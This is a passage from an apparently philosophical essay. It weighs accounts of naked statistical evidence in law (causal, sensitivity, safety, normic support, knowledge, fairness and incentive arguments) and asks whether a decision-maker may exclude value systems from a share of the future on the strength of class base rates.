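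Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* gives a counterexample to the causal account of individualized evidence. Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at a rodeo, and hundreds follow her. The organizers count 1,000 people in the seats and 300 payments, then pick Hannah at random and sue her. Her gatecrashing caused the statistic, so on that account it is individualized evidence against her, although the court has no better reason to find against her than against anyone else there. Something similar could happen with value systems. If the first system of a type inspired most of its violent imitators, it helped cause the base rate of 80 percent, but a decision-maker who knows only the rate can't tell it apart from the other 99.

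Blome-Tillmann also objects that a defendant's guilt can cause evidence only if the defendant is guilty. If proof required evidence caused by guilt, no court could convict an innocent person while meeting the standard of proof, yet blameless courts sometimes do so when the evidence is strong but misleading. This objection is stronger against his simplified version of Thomson's account than against her own. She allowed causes that precede the harm, and she said that individualized evidence can support a false conclusion.

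### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is one possible explanation of why Wells's mock jurors trusted the weigh station attendant. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) defines a belief as sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false.

Two lottery tickets illustrate the problem with naked statistical evidence. Suppose you hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. Even if you lost, you don't seem to know it. Now suppose your ticket has better odds, perhaps one in a thousand, but the newspaper prints winning numbers that don't match yours. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but this time you do seem to know that you lost. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your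 numbers, whereas the odds in the first lottery would have been the same whether you won or lost.

In the Blue Bus case, the market share is like the odds of the first lottery, and an eyewitness's report is like the newspaper, so a finding based on market share alone is insensitive.

Whether the base rate of 80 percent fails in the same way depends on whether a harmless version of the system would have belonged to the same type. Suppose that the system is one of the 80 harmful ones out of 100. If the harm depended on who came to power, a harmless version might have belonged to the same type. In that case, 79 of the 100 systems would still have been harmful and the decision-maker would still have excluded this one, so the judgment would not be sensitive. If the harm comes from the aims that define the type, perhaps the system could have been harmless only with different aims. It would then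 have belonged to another type, and the decision-maker would not have excluded it. The judgment would then be sensitive, although the decision-maker has learned nothing new.

Blome-Tillmann has a courtroom case with the same structure. Sarah can't afford the stadium, so she watches the game at the pub every Saturday. One week she sees people gatecrashing and joins them. The evidence against her is a photograph of her in the stadium and a statistic that 70 percent of those present had not paid. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so a finding against her is sensitive. The finding still seems unacceptable, because the court has the same evidence as in the ordinary Gatecrasher case.

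A sensitivity requirement can also exclude good evidence. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith describes a witness who truthfully reports a blue bus but whose testimony is insensitive, because she has a private grudge and would have blamed the Blue Bus Company anyway. The court knows nothing of the grudge, and it would be odd to criticize the court for believing an unchallenged eyewitness. A false belief can never be sensitive, so blameless mistakes are as much a problem for this requirement as for a strict causal one.

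Smith uses a looting example to show a practical difficulty behind these cases. A hundred people carry televisions out of a store that sold only one, and the police stop one of them, Joe. The evidence is sensitive to Joe's guilt if he stole the television on impulse, because he would otherwise have left without one, but not if he is the paying customer. The court would therefore have to know whether Joe is guilty before it could apply the test. The decision-maker has the same problem, because someone who could say what the value system would have been like had it been harmless would already know much of what makes it harmful.

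Enoch and colleagues rely on a weaker claim that withstands some of these objections. They hold that sensitivity matters often enough, in sufficiently central cases, and that good testimony is usually sensitive while even good statistical evidence is not. This still gives some guidance about value systems. If a system were harmless, the record of how its adherents treated dissenters in a town they controlled would probably have been different, but the rate of harm among systems of its type would probably have been the same, at least when the type doesn't cause the harm.

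### Safety

A belief can also be true by luck when the world could easily have turned out otherwise. A belief is safe if the believer, forming it the same way in very similar situations, would not be wrong. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has used this idea to explain what is wrong with bare statistics. In the Blue Bus case, a rival's bus could easily have been on the road at that moment instead, so a court relying on market share could easily have made a mistake, even though a mistake was improbable.

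The belief in the running example also seems unsafe, because the draw could easily have produced one of the 20 harmless systems, but this problem comes from how the system was selected. Suppose instead that the decision-maker is considering one named doctrine whose aims would lead to atrocities in every situation much like ours. The belief that this doctrine is harmful could not easily have been false, so it would be safe whatever the evidence for it, even if the decision-maker had guessed.

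A defender of safety will reply that the guesser could easily have applied the same method to another doctrine and been wrong. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how broadly one describes the method. The method goes wrong in 20 cases out of 100 if it is described as "excluding whatever belongs to this type", but never if it is described as "excluding this doctrine". Several independent records of what the adherents did in power would meet the safety condition on either description, since losing one record or having one biased chronicler would not have changed the verdict.

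The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that safety, not sensitivity, is what matters in law. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply by questioning why safety should be valuable there at all. Their doubt seems stronger for the doctrine than for the bus case, because people who would suffer under a harmful system gain nothing from the fact that it could easily have been a different one.

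### Normic support

Smith defines support by what would need explaining rather than by what could have happened. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If an eyewitness reports a blue bus but the bus was red, the false report needs an explanation. Perhaps she lied or hallucinated, or a rival's bus carried the blue company's logo. But if the evidence is that 90 percent of the buses in the area are blue, and the bus that caused the harm was red, no further explanation is needed. It could "just so happen" that the bus was one of the other 10 percent.

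This account avoids the problem of having to know the answer first, because even false testimony can provide normic support, and the court can judge from the evidence before it whether the testimony does. Smith offered normic support as a necessary condition that could be combined with a probability threshold, so adopting it would never make it easier to find against a defendant.

If the decision-maker draws one of the hundred systems at random and it turns out to be harmless, nothing needs explaining, so the base rate gives no normic support to exclusion. This is less clear for a doctrine the decision-maker has not drawn at random. Blome-Tillmann points out in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* that climate change threatens 98 percent of insects but not the bark beetle. Because the bark beetle's exception calls for an explanation, the statistic normically supports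 the false claim that climate change threatens the bark beetle.

A value system is more like the bark beetle than the rodeo spectator, because an exception would call for an explanation. If most doctrines with a certain aim ended in mass killing and one did not, a historian would want to know why. The need for an explanation is weaker if 80 percent of the doctrines ended that way than if 98 percent did, because exceptions are more common. It also seems to depend on the assumption that the doctrines share something that produces the harm. Without that assumption, the harmless doctrine may just be one of the 20 percent, with nothing further to explain. So normic support, like the causal account, may allow some class statistics to count against a value system even though similar statistics would not count against a bus company.

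Blome-Tillmann regards this as a defect and illustrates it with the example of a trial. The organizers of a bullfight sue Luis for gatecrashing. Of the 1,000 spectators, 300 paid, and according to leaflets in the arena, activists against bullfighting were responsible. Luis is a 22-year-old student of political science. Surveys show that 86 percent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 percent of people with an academic background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis paid, his presence would need a special explanation, such as a sister who was fighting that day, whereas it would need none if he gatecrashed as a protester. The evidence therefore normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed, but holding him liable because of his age and field of study seems no better than holding John Doe liable for sitting in the stands.

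Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts that bare statistics sometimes provide normic support but argues that the account can still solve the proof paradox. Defending the account this way means giving up the rule that bare statistics can never satisfy a legal standard. That is a significant concession for anyone who hoped normic support would protect value systems from being judged by type, because the exceptions seem most likely to involve statistics about types.

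Evidence can also normically support a claim without making it probable. Smith notes that many things can interfere with an eyewitness's report. Each would explain an error, but together they may make error fairly likely. Similarly, if a movement's leaders have published plans for a massacre and no massacre follows, something must explain why. But leaders die, movements split, armies lose and adherents grow old, so a published plan may normically support a forecast of massacre without making it probable. A decision-maker who adopts the account therefore also needs a probability threshold.

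Smith also acknowledges that a conviction based only on a DNA match from a database violates his standard, because an innocent person could match by chance. He leaves open whether this counts against such convictions or against the standard.

### Relevant alternatives

A bare statistic can also be described as leaving open a possibility that a court ought to rule out. In the philosopher Georgi Gardiner's account of legal proof, the evidence for a claim must rule out the relevant ways the claim could be false, and a court may ignore the far-fetched ones. Stricter standards of proof make more remote possibilities relevant. Blome-Tillmann borrows the philosopher David Lewis's definition of ruling out, which says that evidence rules out a possible situation if one would not have that evidence in that situation.

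The possibility that a rival's bus caused the accident is clearly relevant, and the market share does not eliminate it, because the company would have the same share either way. Reliable testimony does eliminate it, except in far-fetched situations where the witness has been hypnotized or the bus disguised. In the running example, the possibility that the system is one of the 20 harmless ones is highly relevant, and the system's type does not eliminate it, because the harmless systems are of the same type. To exclude it, a decision-maker would have to check the ways in which a system of this type turns out harmless. Its adherents may have reinterpreted the violent passages, may depend on trade with the people they condemn, or may have held power before without hurting anyone. Evidence that ruled out each of these would be much more informative than the base rate.

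The main difficulty is saying what makes a possibility relevant. If very low probability is enough to make it irrelevant, an extreme enough statistic can prove a case, and the account amounts to a probability threshold. If low probability is not enough, a coincidental DNA match stays relevant even at odds of one in a billion, and so does the possibility that a red bus left the matching tire marks and hubcap in Ross's example. Defenders need some other test of relevance, and for value systems it is hard to find one that people with different values would accept.

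Courts already do something like this in lawsuits over toxic substances. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, explains that the plaintiff must show both that a substance can cause an illness and that it caused the plaintiff's illness. To establish the first, some courts accept evidence that exposure more than doubles the risk. The Texas Supreme Court gave an example in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* to explain why. If 6 in 1,000 people develop a condition without taking a drug, and 9 in 1,000 develop it after taking the drug, the drug is probably not the cause in any given case. If more than 12 in 1,000 develop it after taking the drug, the drug may be more likely than not to be the cause. To establish the second, a doctor rules out other plausible causes of the plaintiff's illness, without investigating rare or fanciful ones.

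Sridharan argues that the causal, sensitivity and normic accounts cannot explain why courts accept this evidence, because it is as statistical as the bus count. If he is right, the law has no general rule against bare statistics for these accounts to justify. The reasoning in these cases can also be applied to the hundred systems, by asking how much of the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose that severe suffering follows in 50 out of 100 cases when systems of other types gain power. Then 50 of the 80 harmful outcomes would be expected even without this type's influence, and the type accounts for only the other 30, or 37.5 percent. The type would be more likely than not the cause of a given harmful outcome only if the comparison rate were below 40 in 100. Both calculations assume that the type never prevents suffering that would otherwise have occurred. The case for exclusion depends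 on how much harm exclusion would prevent, and the 80 percent figure measures only how often harm follows.

### Knowledge

Blome-Tillmann finds counterexamples to the other accounts and concludes that statistical evidence alone falls short because it doesn't provide knowledge. You don't know that your lottery ticket lost if you have only the odds, and a court that has only the market share doesn't know whose bus it was.

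Requiring a court to know that a party is liable sounds too demanding for civil cases, where a court may find a party liable despite serious doubts. The philosopher Sarah Moss answers that degrees of confidence can amount to knowledge just as beliefs can, as Enoch, Fisher and Spectre explain in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. On her view, a criminal court must know that the defendant is guilty, while a civil court need only know that the defendant is probably liable. For Moss, a court with only a bare statistic doesn't even know that the defendant is probably liable, because it has not ruled out that this defendant is an exception.

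On this view, a decision-maker in the running example who knows that 80 of the 100 systems are harmful, and nothing else about this one, would not know that it is probably harmful. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it leaves unclear what the decision-maker should say about the odds. Moss's defender can reply that knowing the rate in a class is different from knowing the probability for one member, but that distinction is close to the point in dispute.

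The stricter requirement has the opposite problem, since very little evidence could meet it. Someone in 1945 could know that Nazism had caused severe suffering, and arguably that it would do so again if its adherents regained power. But hardly anyone knows what the adherents of an unfamiliar doctrine would do with a share of the future over thousands of years. If exclusion required such knowledge, a decision-maker would have to admit nearly every value system, including many that almost everyone has good reason to fear.

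### Does someone dividing the future need proof?

These accounts describe what a court needs before it declares that a particular party did a particular thing. Outside court, people often act on much less. Enoch and colleagues mention avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable track record, which seems sensible even for someone who doesn't know that today's sandwiches are bad. A person dividing resources is like the deli customer in that both want a good outcome, and it doesn't obviously matter whether either knows that the particular value system or sandwich is harmful.

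Enoch and colleagues deny that knowledge has this importance even for courts. They ask you to choose the criminal justice system under which your children will live. System A convicts only when its courts know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. System B does less well on knowledge but is more accurate, so it convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring A would be a kind of fetishism. In the later paper, they extend the argument to false acquittals, because a society that accepts more of those for the sake of knowledge accepts more assaults and murders. They also apply it to justification, certainty and every other purely epistemic merit. If such a merit tends to make verdicts more accurate, accuracy is the reason to want it, and otherwise they see no reason to accept more mistakes for its sake.

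Moss replies that a rule of convicting only on knowledge cannot increase false convictions, since nobody can know something false. Enoch and colleagues answer that the designer of a system can only instruct people to try to convict on knowledge, and people who try sometimes fail. They allow that knowledge might be valuable enough to break a tie between two equally accurate systems.

The argument also applies quite easily to excluding value systems. If you were choosing a procedure for your descendants, you could admit every system unless individualized evidence shows that it is harmful, or you could exclude a system based on how often systems of the same class are harmful. Once you have decided how bad it is to admit a harmful system and how bad it is to exclude a harmless one, it is hard to see why your descendants should suffer more so that you could know that each excluded system is harmful.

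The best reply is that exclusion is more like a verdict than like skipping a sandwich. Thomson observed that jurors who declare a defendant guilty know that others will act on what they say. She thought that anyone who invites such reliance needs a guarantee, and that the burden grows with the harm a mistake would do. To tell a friend that there is cold chicken in the icebox, you only need to remember putting it there. If being wrong would have terrible consequences, you ought to get up and look. Excluding a value system would permanently deny it any share of the future, which seems to call for the same kind of check.

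But Thomson also weighed the loss from failing to rely on a true claim. In her view, the burden of proof is heavy when the loss from relying on a false claim would be much greater than that, as in criminal trials, and lighter when the two losses are close, as in civil ones. Someone who thinks that admitting a harmful value system is far worse than excluding a harmless one can therefore use her reasoning to argue for a light burden. Her account strongly protects value systems only if one has already judged wrongful exclusion to be the worse mistake.

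A more promising reply is that the probability could change too easily. In the earlier example, learning that a system teaches that dissenters deserve death raises the probability of grave harm from .8 to .92. Learning that it does not teach this lowers the probability to .67, because 32 of the 48 systems without the doctrine are harmful. A reader could perhaps find out which is true in an afternoon, and a well-founded probability for a permanent decision should be more stable than that. Enoch and colleagues discuss this stability as "resilience" and concede that there may be practical reasons to want it, since a legal system is worse if later evidence keeps overturning its findings. It then looks reasonable to demand evidence about the particular system, but this is a demand to investigate before deciding. If investigation is impossible, the demand no longer applies, and the decision-maker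 still has to choose.

On balance, someone dividing resources needs a well-founded probability, not knowledge. Accounts of what naked statistical evidence lacks are still useful for judging whether a probability is well founded. If 80 of the 100 systems of a type are harmful, a decision-maker who asks what connects the type to the harm, what would have looked different if the system were harmless, and why the other 20 are exceptions will make a better estimate than one who relies on the 80 percent figure alone.

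None of this explains why using a bare statistic would wrong anybody. Adams (2023) argues in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* that epistemic accounts tend to leave this out. The mock jurors' complaint of unfairness fits this view. If Adams is right that the objection is moral, neither a further argument about what counts as knowledge nor a more accurate estimate of p will answer it.

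## Fairness and incentives as reasons to demand individualized evidence

If Adams is right that the objection to bare statistics is moral, someone should have a complaint when a decision-maker relies on them. In a trial, that person is the defendant. When a value system loses its share of the future, it is less clear who has the complaint. A doctrine has no interests, so its loss alone wrongs nobody. The people who hold it may have a complaint, since they would have directed the share. So may members who dissent from the official teaching or are trying to reform it, because the decision-maker judges them by a system they want to change.

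### Judging people by their own choices

In 1992, police in Minneapolis arrested two brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, after watching a package of raw opium being delivered to their apartment. An expert testified that 95 percent of the area's opium smuggling cases involved people of Hmong ancestry, like the Vues. The Hmong made up 6 percent of the population. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to weigh their ancestry. *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (Di Bello and O'Neil 2020) uses the case to introduce profile evidence, which links a person to a type of crime through a characteristic whose correlation with that crime is not accidental.

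Such evidence can seem very strong. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, suppose that the delivery alone made guilt as likely as not. On the usual calculation, which they later reject, the ancestry statistic multiplies the odds by about 15 and raises the probability of guilt to about 93 percent. They don't count the Gatecrasher or the Prisoners as profiling, because the connection to the wrongdoing in those cases is only incidental. A value system's type is closer to a profile if its aims help cause the harm.

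One objection to naked statistical evidence is that it fails to respect people as individuals who make their own choices. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* (Pundik, 2008) attributes this argument to the legal scholar David Wasserman, who made it in 1991. Pundik reworked it in 2008 and again in 2017. According to *Statistical Evidence*, Pundik is concerned with what decision-makers have to assume about people when they infer someone's behavior from statistics. Inferring a person's choice from their group seems to treat the choice as caused by the group. Critics reply that a court can conclude from a profile that someone probably smuggled opium and still think that the person freely chose to do it.

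Di Bello and O'Neil consider a version that is harder to dismiss. Treating people as individuals allows generalizing about them but requires being open to evidence that they are exceptions. An applicant can fairly complain if an employer rejects him because of a criminal record and refuses to look at his years of trustworthy work since, but a defendant who can present evidence in court that he is an exception can't make that complaint, even if the jury also hears the statistic.

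For value systems, this argument supports a right to a hearing. The right would matter most to reforming members, who can show what they have changed. Under a strict class rule, they would learn that none of those changes count. Others who hold a harmless system could use a hearing to explain why it is an exception. The argument doesn't show that a base rate is never enough. In the running example, the decision-maker knows only the system's type, and so isn't ignoring anything. If the adherents had a chance to speak and offered nothing relevant, excluding their system would still treat them as individuals in this sense.

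### The 502nd gatecrasher

A second argument starts from the certainty that some verdicts will be wrong. Some American appeals courts have held that prosecutors violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair trial, when they use contradictory theories to convict several people of a crime that only one person committed. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (Nunn, 2015) applies this idea to the rodeo. Only 501 spectators failed to pay, so if the organizers win against 502 spectators, at least one of those 502 must have paid.

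It would be strange if the 502nd defendant had a defense and the first 501 did not, since the evidence against all of them is the same. Nunn therefore proposes a broader rule. If a statistic would support liability against any randomly selected member of a population, but the members could not all be liable, then imposing liability on even one of them on that evidence violates due process.

In the running example, a mistake isn't guaranteed until the 81st exclusion, but Nunn's rule would forbid even the first. The holders of the 20 harmless systems would be the people with a complaint, although nobody could identify them.

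Nunn accepts that the defense weakens as the probability of guilt rises, and uses the Prisoners to show where it fails. But the hundred prisoners cannot all be guilty if only 99 took part, just as the spectators cannot all be gatecrashers if only 501 were. If the defense is weaker for the prisoners because fewer of them are innocent, then what matters is how many mistakes the rule would cause, and the expected-loss calculation already counts those.

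A policy that is sure to make some mistakes also need not involve a contradiction. A prosecutor who tells two juries that two different men fired the only shot has told one of them something false. But a decision-maker can say of each of the hundred systems that it has an 80 percent chance of causing severe suffering without saying anything false, because all hundred statements can be true together. The decision-maker runs into a contradiction only by declaring each system to be harmful. So the due-process argument is a good reason to be careful about what the decision-maker says when excluding a system, but a weaker reason not to exclude it.

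### Unequal risks for the harmless

Di Bello and O'Neil describe the unfairness more precisely. They argue that innocent defendants have a right to "equal protection," meaning a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparable charges. In their example, defendants without a college degree reoffend more often, so mistakenly acquitting a guilty one leads to more crime on average. Weighing the expected harms could therefore favor trying them under a lower standard of proof, or with six jurors where graduates get twelve. An innocent defendant without a degree could object to this even if everyone involved cared about both groups equally.

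Profile evidence creates the same inequality. When jurors give it the weight it deserves, it raises the risk of conviction only for innocent people who fit a profile. Eyewitnesses, physical traces and motives can implicate anyone, though they may implicate some innocent people more often than others. For example, a white eyewitness is 56 percent more likely than a Black eyewitness to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. Jurors who know this can correct for it by giving the testimony less weight, whereas giving a profile its correct weight is what makes the risks unequal.

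Di Bello and O'Neil note that their argument doesn't cover the Gatecrasher, because anyone might end up in a crowd like that. Their argument applies better to types of value system, since a decision-maker can tell in advance which systems belong to which type. If the rule is to exclude every class in which more than half the systems are harmful, the 20 harmless systems in the running example are certain to lose their shares, while a harmless system in a class where only five in a hundred are harmful runs no risk. All of these harmless systems may be equally benign, and the holders of the 20 could reasonably ask why they should lose everything because of what other groups do.

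One might reply that people choose their values but not whether they are Hmong. Di Bello and O'Neil mostly resist this kind of reply, because they don't think that choosing to stay unmarried, for example, should expose an innocent person to a higher risk of conviction. They concede that the reply is more plausible for some choices, such as associating with members of a criminal organization. Joining a movement that preaches massacre seems comparable to that, but growing up in a religion with a few violent branches doesn't.

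The right belongs only to the innocent, so it does not protect a system that is one of the 80 harmful ones. Yet a dissenter inside that system may have spent years opposing the aims that make it harmful. Individualized evidence about the system would not help her, because it would confirm that the system is dangerous. Being fair to her would require assessing her values separately from the system's.

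*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) narrows the account, arguing that the original version covers too much because unequal risks are not always unfair. On the narrower version, unequal risks of misclassification are objectionable when people face them because of protected or socially salient characteristics. Many legal systems treat religion as a protected characteristic, but few would protect a preference for one theory of welfare over another. On this view, two equally harmless value systems might have different claims only because one counts as a religion.

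Applying either version to forecasts raises a larger problem. Di Bello and O'Neil treat a previous burglary conviction as profile evidence, since lawmakers know before any new burglary who has one. By the same reasoning, a massacre by a system's own adherents would be part of a profile, and so would its founding text. A court that sets profiles aside can still use witnesses and fingerprints, but there are none for a harm that hasn't happened yet. If equal protection governed exclusion, it would forbid nearly all the available evidence, including the individualized evidence that critics of class statistics want. Di Bello and O'Neil avoid this result by confining their argument to verdicts in criminal trials, and they leave open whether it extends even to police searches.

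### Exclusion as blame and exclusion as precaution

How much a court's scruples about naked statistical evidence matter for excluding value systems depends on the purpose of exclusion. They seem appropriate if exclusion condemns people, but may be out of place if it only guards against a danger.

Enoch and Spectre (2021), in *Statistical Resentment*, describe a workplace where almost everyone speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. They think it would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague because of that proportion, however high, although a reliable report from someone else that this colleague does it might justify resentment. The wrong done to the colleague can't be the whole explanation, because praise on the same basis is just as odd. If most analytic philosophers had the courage to speak truth to power, that would hardly be a reason to admire a particular one for courage.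 A doctor who refused to diagnose a patient from statistics, however, would be negligent.

Enoch and Spectre find no single explanation that fits all their cases, so they settle for several partial ones. One is that people sometimes have only a statistic because they inquired badly. Someone might find out how common backbiting is in the office but never ask the colleague about it, which is a failure of inquiry even if the resulting probability is correct. A decision-maker who studies a class but never contacts the group in question can be criticized for the same reason.

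If excluding a value system means declaring its adherents guilty, the 80 percent base rate doesn't justify it. But individualized evidence might not justify it either. Enoch and Spectre also consider resenting people for things they haven't done yet, which seems wrong even when the evidence is about the particular person and is good enough for knowledge. Although people can be blamed for atrocities they have committed, no forecast, however specific, justifies blaming them for future ones. So anyone who thinks of exclusion as blame for future harm should object to it altogether, not just ask for better evidence.

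Excluding a value system as a precaution is more like the doctor's diagnosis, or a judge's decision about whether to detain a suspect before trial, where judges commonly consider age, employment and criminal history. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that people object less to profiles there partly because the judge is asking whether the suspect will commit any offense, not whether the suspect committed a particular one. The question about a value system is usually similarly general, which removes much of Schauer's worry about specification. Even within the law, blame may matter less in some areas than in others. Ross notes that it is controversial whether moral blame plays any role in civil judgments.

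People acting out of precaution can still treat others badly. Enoch and Spectre see nothing wrong with buying an Asian car because Asian cars tend to be fuel-efficient, but they do see a problem with choosing a classmate for a math assignment because children of Asian descent tend to be good at math, even if only to break a tie. Since a doctrine seems more like the car and a believer more like the classmate, it may be acceptable to judge a doctrine by its type but not to infer that a particular believer is dangerous.

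An exclusion can be called a precaution without being one. A permanent ban can look like a punishment to the people it excludes, and members of a religion might take it as an insult whatever the official reason. A decision-maker who only wanted to reduce a risk would have no reason to accuse anyone and would reconsider if new evidence came in. It would also matter whether harmless people got something in return for being excluded. Di Bello and O'Neil report that some philosophers in the debate about police profiling think it reasonable to ask innocent people to accept more searches for the sake of security, provided that society reciprocates in other ways.

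### What potential victims can claim

All these arguments concern unfairness to the party that loses its share, but refusing to act on statistics can also be unfair to victims, as the asbestos cases showed. Nunn reports that the jurist Richard Eggleston argued similarly about the rodeo, holding that any injustice in ruling against the spectator doesn't outweigh the injustice of refusing a remedy to organizers who have the odds in their favor. Ross adds that a rule of evidence applies to a whole class of cases, so one should judge it by its cumulative effects. In the running example, if nobody could find individualized evidence, a rule that always required it would admit all 80 harmful systems.

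Di Bello and O'Neil answer this for trials. They grant that innocent people who fit a profile might gain overall from easier convictions, if the guilty people who fit it mostly prey on them. That would justify the policy to them as citizens, but not once they are on trial. Di Bello and O'Neil compare the policy to a lottery that picks ten patients out of a hundred for deadly experiments to save the other ninety. The lottery improves everyone's chances of survival, yet it is hard to justify the experiments to the ten who are picked.

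This answer shows that the holders of a harmless system still have a complaint even if the policy protects many other people, and perhaps them too, but not that the complaint should prevail. An innocent defendant could lose his liberty, while the holders of an excluded system lose control over resources that would shape other people's lives. A claim to that kind of power seems weaker than a claim not to go to prison, and the potential victims' claim to avoid severe suffering is about as strong as any claim can be.

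The expected-loss calculation can include unfairness as part of the loss from a wrongful exclusion. This changes the verdict on the hundred systems only if it raises that loss to more than four times the loss from a wrongful inclusion. *Trial by Statistics* (Di Bello, 2019) instead treats fairness as a constraint on maximizing expected utility, so a court may not convict one of the prisoners on the statistic alone. Such a constraint is plausible when the state punishes people, but it is much harder to defend if respecting it means admitting 80 systems that lead to severe suffering.

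However, the claims of victims and of harmless systems don't always conflict. Both groups would benefit from an investigation that separated the 20 from the 80, and a decision-maker who skips it when it could be done with reasonable effort fails them both. Fairness is therefore a strong reason to look for individualized evidence, but a much weaker reason to admit a dangerous class when the search fails.

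### The incentive to reform

A class rule might also be unwise because of its effect on behavior. If the rodeo organizers could recover the price of admission from everyone in the stands, a spectator who paid at the gate might have to pay twice, so it would be cheaper to climb the fence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argued that people have less reason to obey the law if they face the same evidence whether or not they obey it. Di Bello and colleagues attribute a similar view to the legal scholar Christian Dahlman, who argued in 2020 that verdicts based on such evidence weaken the deterrent effect of criminal trials. In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* (2021), Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan point out that a legal system that encouraged bad behavior could be a problem even if it reliably penalized wrongdoers and spared everyone else.

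Di Bello and O'Neil raise two objections to using this incentive argument to explain what is wrong with profile evidence in trials. First, profiles are rarely enough to convict on their own, so people who fit them still have good reason to obey the law. Second, the state owes deterrence to the public, so weakening it doesn't wrong the defendant in particular. Neither objection does much to defend a pure class rule. The first doesn't apply, because such a rule does decide on the statistic alone. The second doesn't show that the rule is wise, because a rule can be unwise without wronging anyone.

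A small model makes the argument more precise. Let V be the value of a share to a group, and c the cost of reform. Let q1 be the group's chance of inclusion if it reforms, and q0 its chance if it doesn't. Reform brings an expected q1V − c, and staying the same brings q0V, so the group has reason to reform only if

(q1 − q0)V > c.

A pure class rule depends only on type. If reform doesn't change the type, q1 equals q0 and the left side is zero. No group will then give up anything to reform in order to get a share, however much it wants one.

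Individualized evidence doesn't have to be very good to change this. Suppose the decision-maker admits the systems the evidence favors, and the evidence is right 70 percent of the time. A reformed group then has a 70 percent chance of inclusion, and an unreformed one has a 30 percent chance. If V is 100, reform is worth any sacrifice below 40. Even evidence as weak as Mrs. Brown's testimony, which was right 60 percent of the time, makes reform worth any sacrifice below 20.

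The less accurate rule can therefore be better. Excluding all hundred systems is correct in 80 cases, while relying on individualized evidence is correct in only 70. But relying on individualized evidence may also reduce the number of harmful systems. We can calculate how large the reduction must be by counting each exclusion as 0, each admission of a harmless system as a gain of 1, and each admission of a harmful one as a loss of 9.

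| Harmful systems that reform | Harmless systems admitted | Harmful systems admitted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 14 | 24 | −202 |
| 40 of 80 | 42 | 12 | −66 |
| 60 of 80 | 56 | 6 | +2 |

Excluding every system scores 0, so the individualized rule does better only if at least 60 of the 80 harmful systems reform. If the evidence were right 90 percent of the time, more than 30 would be enough.

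On these figures, groups also have reason to doubt that the decision-maker will act on favorable evidence. Before any group reforms, a system with favorable evidence still has a probability of about .63 of being harmful (.24 / (.24 + .14)), so a decision-maker with a threshold of .1 would exclude it anyway. Groups that foresee this have no reason to reform. To give them one, the decision-maker would have to make a binding promise to follow the evidence, and would lose heavily if few groups responded.

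The comparison with criminal law also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Courts need deterrence because a trial comes after the crime, but a group without a share can't misuse one. Removing the incentive to reform is still harmful, because the world loses the good that a reformed system might have done, and the group may go on hurting people with whatever power it already has. But these harms may be much smaller than the harm of admitting the group.

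Value systems raise a further problem for incentives. A thief who gives up stealing still enjoys his freedom as much as before, but a group that gives up its final aims would gain a share to use for different aims, which its present members might not want at all. If they value a share under the new aims at only W, the condition becomes q1W − q0V > c. Incentives should therefore work best at changing the rules by which a group pursues its aims, such as a willingness to use violence, and worst at changing the aims themselves.

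### When a class rule still rewards reform

The result that q1 equals q0 depends on how the decision-maker defines the reference class. In the earlier example, systems that teach that dissenters deserve death have a .92 probability of grave harm, and others of the same type have a .67 probability. A rule that excludes every class above .8 would exclude a group for as long as it taught this doctrine and admit it afterwards. Dropping the doctrine would raise the group's chance of inclusion from 0 to 1, which is a stronger incentive than any fallible investigation could give.

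Class rules remove a group's incentive to behave well only when they rely on features the group can't change, such as the century in which it arose. A rule based on past atrocities has a mixed effect. Di Bello and O'Neil credit Enoch and Fisher with observing that using old convictions as evidence doesn't weaken anyone's reason to avoid a first crime. Similarly, a rule against systems with a violent past would discourage a first massacre, but groups that had already committed one would gain nothing by changing.

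Changeable features have their own drawback, because some are easy to fake. Deleting a passage from a catechism is far easier than persuading a million people to stop believing it. If a share depended on the deletion, many groups would delete the passage and keep the belief, and systems without the passage would then be less safe than they were when the figures were collected. The incentive is useful only if a group can't easily drop the feature without also giving up what makes it dangerous.

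Even a class with fixed features might influence people who haven't yet joined one. A founder or convert who knows that one type of value system gets a share and another doesn't has a reason to choose the first. This could matter over centuries, but only if founders know the rule, care about a distant share and regard the choice as open. Someone who claims to have received a revelation is unlikely to take base rates into account.

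Existing groups could also try to improve the record of their class. If the rule excludes any class in which more than half the systems are harmful, 30 of the 80 harmful ones would have to reform before the others in the class could be admitted. Each reform lowers the rate by only one percentage point, so each group would prefer to wait for others to reform.

The prospect of a share can give a group in a class with fixed features a reason to change only if the group can qualify on its own evidence. Kaye, whom Nunn discusses, thought that courts might discount bare statistics to encourage plaintiffs to find better evidence. With value systems, the groups often have the best access to the evidence, and a chance of admission would give them a reason to produce it. It would also help reforming members argue with hard-liners, who under a pure class rule could truthfully say that moderation would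 gain the group no share.

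## Whether the rate of a class carries over to one of its members

In every calculation so far, a system from a class with an 80 percent base rate of grave harm has had a .8 probability of causing such harm. That is reasonable in the running example, where the decision-maker knows only that the system is one of the hundred. But a real value system belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ widely.

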